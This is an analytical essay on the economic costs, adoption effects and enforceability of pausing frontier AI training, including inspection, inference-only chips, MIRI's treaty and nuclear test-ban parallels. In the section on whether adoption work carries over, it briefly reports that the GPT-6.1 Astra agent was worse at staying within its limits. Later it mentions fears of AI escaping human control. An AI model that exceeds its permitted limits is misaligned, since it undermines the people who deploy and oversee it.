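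Investors also had other reasons to buy. Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the rumours and some experts think they are overblown, but an investor who believed them might have paid more for the shares. Investors could also expect Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100 soon, which would force funds that track the index to buy its shares. JPMorgan estimated the next day that those funds would need about $12.7 billion worth.

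Even if the delay pleased investors, it lasted six weeks and involved one company. Investors might react very differently to a year-long pause across the industry.

Limits on data centres hurt AI shares much more. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually a fall of at least 10% from its peak, after voters in the American midterm elections backed such limits. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that seven of the largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in combined value in the six weeks or so to 21 November.

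Voters weren't the only cause of these market movements. Investors were already worried about debt and uncertain profits, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. When he returned on 23 November, Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% in a day, according to HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*, which also mentions high interest rates. With several causes at work, nobody can tell from these movements how the market priced a pause.

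A limit on data centres also differs from a pause on training because it reduces the computing power available for every use, while a company that only delays a training run keeps all its chips and can sell their output. However, a long pause by every company could affect Nvidia much as a construction limit would, because nobody would need chips for bigger training runs.

Companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out would be the most exposed to a pause. The yield on bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, one such company, had risen to almost 18% by 25 November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Lenders ask for that much only when they see a serious risk of not being repaid. If a pause lowered the rent for AI chips, CoreWeave could fail even in Anthropic's most profitable year.

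One failure could then spread to others. According to The Standard, the European Central Bank has warned that AI companies' debts are hard to judge because the companies have stakes in one another and commitments to one another. Amazon and Google, for example, both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A wave of bankruptcies would harm society through lost wages and lending. The fall in share prices would mostly reflect the profits that investors had expected from the missing models, so adding it to the lost benefits of those models would count part of those benefits twice.

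Limits on construction might also slow training, even without a rule that restricts it. A finance professor predicts in the Mint column that if computing power becomes scarce, investors will make AI companies use less of it to develop models and more to earn money.

### Should a buyer wait?

In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that people may adopt a technology more slowly because they expect it to improve. A buyer who installs today's version may soon be stuck with an outdated one, so waiting can make sense even if today's version is already worth having. If the same is true of AI, rapid progress causes some of the slow adoption that the harvest argument relies on, and a pause would remove that part of the delay.

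In an invented example, a firm plans five years ahead and treats money next year as equal to money today. It must spend 100 to build an AI model into its work. Today's model would then yield 30 a year, and next year's would yield 45.

If the firm has to redo all the work for a new model, it does best to stick with whichever model it adopts first. Adopting now nets 50 (five years at 30, minus 100), while waiting a year for the new model nets 80 (four years at 45, minus 100), so the firm waits. If a pause lasts all five years, waiting gets the firm the same model a year later and nets only 20, so it adopts now.

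If all the work carries over to the new model, the firm pays for adoption only once. It gets 30 in the first year and 45 in each of the next four, so adopting now nets 110, while waiting still nets 80.

| The firm's net gain over five years | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Better model next year, work must be redone | 50 | **80** |
| Better model next year, work carries over | **110** | 80 |
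| Pause for all five years | **50** | 20 |

When the work of adopting a model carries over to the better model, expected progress speeds adoption. A firm that had to spend 180 instead of 100 would adopt now if it expected the better model, because it would net 30. Under the pause, it would never adopt, because doing so would lose it 30.

Most firms are probably somewhere in between. If a firm must redo a share s of the work, adopting now and upgrading next year nets 110 − 100s, compared with 80 from waiting. Waiting gives up a year's yield of 30 from today's model but saves the cost of redoing work, which is 100s because the whole job costs 100. Adopting now therefore nets more when s is below 30%.

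A pause leaves the waiting firm worse off, even though it adopts a year earlier. The firm gains 30 in the first year and loses 15 in each of the next four, so it ends with 50 instead of 80. But if many firms are waiting, a short pause could raise the economy's gains from AI during the pause. The earlier worked example doesn't account for this.

### Does the work carry over?

Software that sends requests to a model and uses the answers seems easy to move to a new model. Developers on Vercel's gateway started using GPT-6 Astra within two days, which they could hardly have done if they had needed to rebuild their products. However, they had chosen a service designed to make switching easy.

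PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* reports that companies have built Claude Code into their software testing and release systems and their compliance rules "at a depth that a model swap does not dislodge". The note is about customers' reluctance to leave Anthropic, so it is only indirect evidence about upgrades. But if Anthropic puts a better model inside the same tool, customers can presumably keep most of what they built around it.

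The obstacles that Amodei listed to Patel include changing a company's security permissions, rewriting old software that checks code before release, and getting staff used to a new way of working. Much of this work would still be useful with a better model. Safety checks, which are also on his list, may not carry over, because a new agent may be worse than the old one at staying within its limits, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. A careful bank would test each new model again before letting it move money.

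Of the work companies do to adopt AI, reorganisation may need the most redoing when models improve. Suppose an insurer designs its claims department so that a person reviews every decision the model makes. If next year's model needs review on only one claim in 50, the insurer has to redesign the department to get most of the gain. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor faced a similar second redesign when small motors became practical.

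Buyers don't seem to be waiting in large numbers for better models, at least among those who can start cheaply. According to Hindustan Times, almost 12,000 customers each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, up from under 1,000 a year earlier. They started paying while models were improving very fast. Many pay only for what they use, so they don't lose by starting before the next price cut. When Anthropic reduced the cost of a task by about 40% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, companies that had already connected Claude to their work could benefit at once.

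Mikhailov says in PYMNTS that "enterprises won't stop adopting AI just because they don't have newer models to deploy". She also says that most of them don't use the newest models. If she is right, they are probably not waiting for the next release.

On this evidence, the carry-over case is probably more common among current heavy users, and the redo case among organisations that still have to reorganise. A pause would then help adoption most where AI has made the least difference so far. It would also give some firms less reason to start an expensive project that only a better model would make worthwhile.

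### When the pause will end

Buyers and investors would both react to when they expect a pause to end. Suppose a one-year pause delays the better model from next year to the year after. The firm that has to redo its work would net 35 by waiting two years for that model and 50 by adopting now, so it adopts now. But if AI companies save up improvements and release a model that yields 60 when the pause ends, waiting nets 80. The firm then waits two years instead of the one it would have waited without a pause. Knowing when the pause will end speeds up this firm's adoption only if the model released then yields less than 50.

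Suppose nobody knows when the pause will end, and the firm thinks the better model will arrive in a year with probability p. If it doesn't arrive, the firm will adopt today's model then. Waiting nets 80p + 20(1 − p), which is more than the 50 from adopting now if p is above one half. Constant rumours that a pause is about to end could therefore keep the firm waiting almost as effectively as progress does. If the firm sees no sign of the pause ending, it adopts now and can spend more on reorganising, since no new model will make that work obsolete.

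Investors have already paid for much of what they expect to need. Anthropic could get through a one-year pause with a fixed end. It held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion, according to WPXI. OpenAI has less room because it may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to a report by The Information cited in Világgazdaság. A fixed end would at least let lenders estimate when demand for training would return.

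If companies don't know when a pause will end, they will find it hard to decide how many chips to order. A company that stops ordering may have too few when its rivals resume training, while one that keeps ordering may have to pay for data centres it can't fill with customers. Lenders would probably charge companies like CoreWeave even more for that risk. Governments could reduce the problem by announcing the start of a pause a year or two ahead, before companies commit to the next round of data centres. However, companies might use the notice to rush through one more training run.

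An indefinite pause would eliminate whatever part of today's share prices depends on better models. Companies could stop preparing for larger training runs, and the strongest might become quite profitable, at least until competitors with equally good models forced their prices down. They would still owe money on the data centres they had already ordered. Anthropic's contract with Amazon, for example, runs until 2036.

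## How long a pause could last

A pause can end in three ways. Governments or voters can decide that they are giving up too much, since the loss grows each year as companies run out of new uses for existing models. Developers can find methods so efficient that the rules no longer stop anyone from passing the old frontier. Or one of the parties can resume training, openly or in secret.

Rivals are the main limit on a pause of up to about two years. Over a decade, the main limit probably becomes better training methods, because they let a cheater use fewer chips every year. As the losses from delay grow, governments also have more reason to cheat or abandon the pause.

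### A few weeks

Society loses very little during a pause of a few weeks, and training methods barely improve in that time. In the earlier worked example, even a six-month pause caused almost no loss. The company that pauses risks more, because every week gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and the best researchers, as Rodriguez argued for 80,000 Hours. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. That seems too pessimistic for a few weeks, since OpenAI and Anthropic both managed pauses of that length in 2026, but it is more plausible for a year.

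A government can remove this worry within its own borders by stopping every company at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways for the United States to slow down. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers.

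The requirement would make fuller use of existing models than any other proposal. It would also stop companies from testing better training methods or using their own models as AI researchers, which an ordinary limit on training runs would allow. Taken literally, though, it would forbid experiments on controlling AI, which are the reason most supporters want more time, and it would leave no compute for repairing a flawed model already on sale. These problems would get worse every month, but the AI Futures Project sees the requirement only as a stopgap until the government has measures that let training resume.

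*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests a milder policy. The government would decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. A company could tolerate this for much longer than a ban on all research. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that even this policy would do more good than harm, partly because a government might implement it badly.

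### One or two years

If only American companies paused, the length of their lead over Chinese companies would limit how long the pause could last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models and adopt methods that American labs have already proven. The article concludes that the United States could slow down by itself and keep its lead more easily than many people think, but that conclusion is about limits on research and delayed releases. A complete halt would make the lead harder to keep.

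Even then, the follower would have less and less to copy as it got closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this effect in a model of two countries:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month (δ = 0.106). At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying. Copying contributes less as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. On these figures, a country with a six-month lead could pause alone for about a year before losing it, twice the length of the lead itself. But both the six months and the 12 come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the model to them, so it offers an explanation of those figures but no independent support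 for them.

If both countries stop, neither falls behind, but each has to worry that the other is training in secret. Each therefore pays for monitoring, in the hope of discovering a secret programme in time to respond. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips and reaches the old frontier sooner. The follower would need 12 months to get there if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it started two years in. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to make cheating unattractive. A country has no reason to stay in the agreement once monitoring costs it more than it gains from the agreement.

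In the example, the agreement could last 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last 31.8 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to it. Verified commitments by both countries to do more safety research would extend the agreement to 25.5 months. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

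These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on Gan's assumptions about how much each country values the agreement, and they count from when AI can already automate machine learning engineering. Gan also holds the value of the agreement constant. If existing models still have a lot to offer, both countries lose little from a pause at first and can accept a good deal of monitoring. As they forgo more new models, the agreement becomes worth less to them, so it would probably break down earlier than these figures suggest.

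In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres. This five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the longest agreement above, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute, or both.

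Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted the country to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. *AI breakout time* proposes designing a pause around the same quantity, the time a country would need to build what it had promised not to build.

The best length also depends on when the pause starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a 12-month pause at different points in a "takeoff period", when AI progress speeds up sharply. A pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard, because the company spends a year running a model that isn't very dangerous. It later subtracts 0.201, because the company has more chips by then and gets through the dangerous stages faster. Together these effects raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about a fifth. A pause that starts after month 12.8 does more harm than good, because the company spends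 the year running a much more dangerous model. The result for an early pause assumes that risk rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If a sudden jump in progress adds more risk than that, as people who worry about a compute overhang believe, an early pause could also do more harm than good.

### Why the cost depends on inspectors

If inspectors can't tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, governments may have to switch the chips off. The world would then lose the use of existing models, which was supposed to limit the losses from a pause.

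People who have studied inspection disagree about how well it would work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who could examine the hardware and question employees. There is some precedent for inspection between rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites (*Who Can Say No?*).

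Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the American government, is more sceptical. He tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to be confident that China has stopped. He calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and expects the two presidents to make a deal only after an AI disaster has killed people.

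The statistician William Fithian agrees that the tools are still immature, but he told Nautilus that the scale of frontier training makes up for this. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and by his account all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Inspectors who could miss a small experiment might still notice a run that large. This is reassuring for a pause of a year or two, but as training methods improve, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller runs.

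### A pause built into the chips

An October 2026 working paper proposes a "hardwired pause" lasting about ten years. More than two dozen researchers wrote it, including Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the AI researcher David Krueger.

Under the proposal, factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making inference-only chips. Holliday explains in the interview that inference-only chips restrict operations that training needs and specialise in those that inference needs. Governments could also require the chips to run only models that had passed safety tests. One design builds the architecture and weights of a single approved model into the chip.

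Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in Mint that companies already make model-specific chips, but that their appeal is limited because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that problem and give chipmakers a reason to design hardware around existing models. But a chip with fixed weights presumably couldn't run a repaired version of its model, so a serious flaw discovered in the third year of a pause might mean replacing the hardware.

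Companies would at first keep using their training-capable chips under supervision, then retire them as inference-only chips became available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. Until then, a hardwired pause would depend on inspecting ordinary chips. In Gan's main example, the agreement breaks down after about a year and a half, so the pause might fail before the new chips were ready.

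*AI breakout time* argues that governments could control the supply of new chips because so few companies can make the equipment. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on a single German company for the mirrors. The paper also points out that inspectors can trace a $400 million machine much more easily than a $40,000 purchase. Krueger (2026) says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Companies usually declare such expensive equipment to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions.

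A hardwired pause would stop the growth in training compute that undermines the agreement in Gan's model. With compute fixed, a follower that cheated would take about 15 months to catch up under Gan's equations, no matter when it started, so the agreement could last indefinitely. But better training methods help a cheater in much the same way as extra chips do, and Gan doesn't model them separately. If training became three times as efficient every year and each gain counted like an equal gain in compute, the agreement would break down after about 25 months under the same equations. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would break down after about 14 months.

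### Can it last ten years?

The authors say in Mint that the pause could continue "for a decade or more", depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. That condition matters a great deal. If Astra took 100,000 chips, the number needed to repeat its training in the same time would fall as follows:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
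|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44,000 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 times | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |
| 6 times | 2,800 | 13 | less than 1 |

Repeating Astra's training would only bring a cheat back to the old frontier, so taking a real lead would require more chips than repeating it would take. Even so, inspectors could not enforce a ten-year pause if methods kept improving threefold a year. If methods improved 1.5 times a year, which is roughly the pace to expect if most past progress depended on growing scale, inspectors would have to find every hidden cluster of a couple of thousand chips.

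Krueger's 99.9% could still leave out enough chips to repeat Astra's training. If the world had 20 million chips like those used for Astra (an invented figure), the missing 0.1% would be 20,000. A single government that held all of them could repeat the training after about four years at the slow rate, or about 18 months at the threefold rate.

Methods would probably improve more slowly under a hardwired pause than they do now, because researchers would gradually lose the chips they use for experiments. However, many past improvements took very little compute. One proposal is to create "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects under international supervision. This work could help medicine and safety research, but the findings might also make secret training cheaper.

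The benefits lost to delay would also be large by then. In the earlier worked example, AI would yield 89 a year after ten years with a pause and about 800 without one. That gap depends on the frontier growing by 30% a year throughout. Under the farmer's assumption of steady adoption, the figures would be only 100 with a pause and 180 without one. Whether these losses end the pause before better methods do depends on how dangerous governments still think the next model would be.

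### The authors' answer on the economy, and their caveats

Proponents of a ten-year halt argue that it need not cause a crash, despite the heavy investment in AI, because countries would keep the economic benefits of inference. Krueger says the plan would work without "tanking the U.S. economy". Chip factories would still have chips to make, and businesses would keep their AI tools.

The plan works well for people who use AI but less well for investors. Companies replace AI chips every few years anyway, so a gradual phase-out might not destroy much of the hardware's value. But the plan wouldn't protect investors from the other losses a long pause would bring.

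A hardwired pause might hurt customers by reducing competition, because developers behind the frontier would eventually have no chips to catch up with. Mint warns that the developers of existing frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. If those developers doubled their prices, existing models would be worse substitutes for new ones, even though they worked as well as before.

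The authors also warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently thorough census of existing chips, and that American and Chinese policymakers might not have the patience for it. They answer the worry about patience partly by arguing that later losses can outweigh the gain from cheating. But the plan assumes that both governments want to pause if each can be confident the other has stopped. Holliday told Nautilus that getting them to that point may be the hardest part.

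Krueger is more hopeful about American voters. In November 2026, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and he says Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause on AI development. But people who voted against data centres may not support ten years without a new frontier model, and the pause would have to survive at least two presidential elections. Visible benefits from existing models would help, because voters are more likely to tolerate a ban when life keeps improving.

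### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), could last even longer. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap used in the earlier table on efficiency. A separate limit would apply to post-training, and governments would monitor permitted runs above a lower threshold. Hardware-tracking rules would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

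Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who presented a version of the agreement in 2026, write that it would preserve "access to current, safe AI applications". A hospital could therefore keep its existing tools, but governments could use the word "safe" to justify withdrawing a model like Astra if they thought it was too dangerous. The more models they withdrew, the more the treaty would resemble a ban on use. MIRI wants the halt mainly because it fears that AI could escape human control and cause extinction, so it would presumably accept far greater losses than the harvest argument promises. Keeping existing models makes the treaty easier for everyone else to accept.

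Scher and colleagues think that the halt could last for decades. If efficiency triples annually, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold developers below the old frontier for only about six years. To slow these efficiency gains, the treaty restricts dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Its low threshold for clusters also helps. On the assumptions in the table above, 16 chips could repeat Astra's training after about eight years if efficiency triples annually, or 22 years if it grows 1.5 times annually. The true figures would be a little longer because an H100 is less powerful than the chips OpenAI used. A halt lasting decades would therefore depend on the research restrictions working, and governments would find research much harder to monitor than data centres.

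A limit on capability, such as Amodei's proposal to block models that outpace safety measures, wouldn't loosen as training methods improved. In September he had also suggested limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers the capability limit, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Such a pause would have no fixed length, because it would end when safety measures caught up. OpenAI's leaders have called for something similar, with shared limits that rise only as safeguards are shown to work, but they haven't named anyone to enforce it. An enforcer would still have to find the small training runs that better methods made possible, and judge how capable a model would be before its developer finished training it.

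### The record of nuclear testing

Nuclear powers have tried something similar. They kept the weapons they had already tested and stopped testing new ones.

The first pause in nuclear testing lasted less than three years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but they had no inspections and no binding agreement. France hadn't joined, and it tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union began testing again in September 1961, and within two months it had set off dozens of bombs, including the most powerful ever detonated. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union.

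The American moratorium on nuclear testing, which began in 1992, has lasted much longer. Congress imposed it after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had stopped testing. Since then, the government has run a large programme to keep the existing weapons working. Scientists inspect ageing warheads, simulate explosions on supercomputers and replace worn parts. The United States didn't resume explosive testing even after India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons.

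American leaders could give up nuclear tests because they trusted the weapons they had, and they kept paying for a maintenance programme to make sure those weapons still worked. A long AI pause would need a similar programme to repair models, update their knowledge and protect them against new attacks. But the post-training that repairs a model can also make it more capable, whereas a simulation that checks an old warhead doesn't improve it.

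When the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, the Soviet Union could test many weapons quickly because it had prepared them while the moratorium was in force. AI companies could similarly save up training methods during a pause and start very large runs on the day it ended.

Other parts of the comparison don't carry over. A warhead still deters after a rival builds a better one, because it can still destroy a city, so a country can tolerate some progress elsewhere. An AI developer can lose customers within days when a better model appears, and old models are less useful for defending computer systems against attackers with newer ones. A country could therefore tolerate much less cheating in an AI pause than in a test ban. Cheating may also be harder to detect, since seismometers in other countries can pick up all but quite small underground explosions but can't detect a training run.

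The losses from an AI pause would also grow each year in a way that those from the nuclear test moratorium did not, because people expect new AI models to help cure diseases and speed up their work, and new warheads offered no such benefits. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests when it stopped, more than any other country, and a freeze helped preserve that advantage. American AI companies are in a similar position today, so a pause might win support more easily in Washington than in Beijing.

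The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws a gloomier lesson from a different nuclear agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it took effect, and the article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with keeping the number so low. This is relevant to whether an AI agreement could keep outsiders from joining the race, but it is weak evidence about whether countries that already have a technology can agree to stop improving it.

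More encouragingly, the history of nuclear testing suggests that a pause could last even if Harris is right that the Senate would never ratify an AI treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, but the American moratorium on testing continued.
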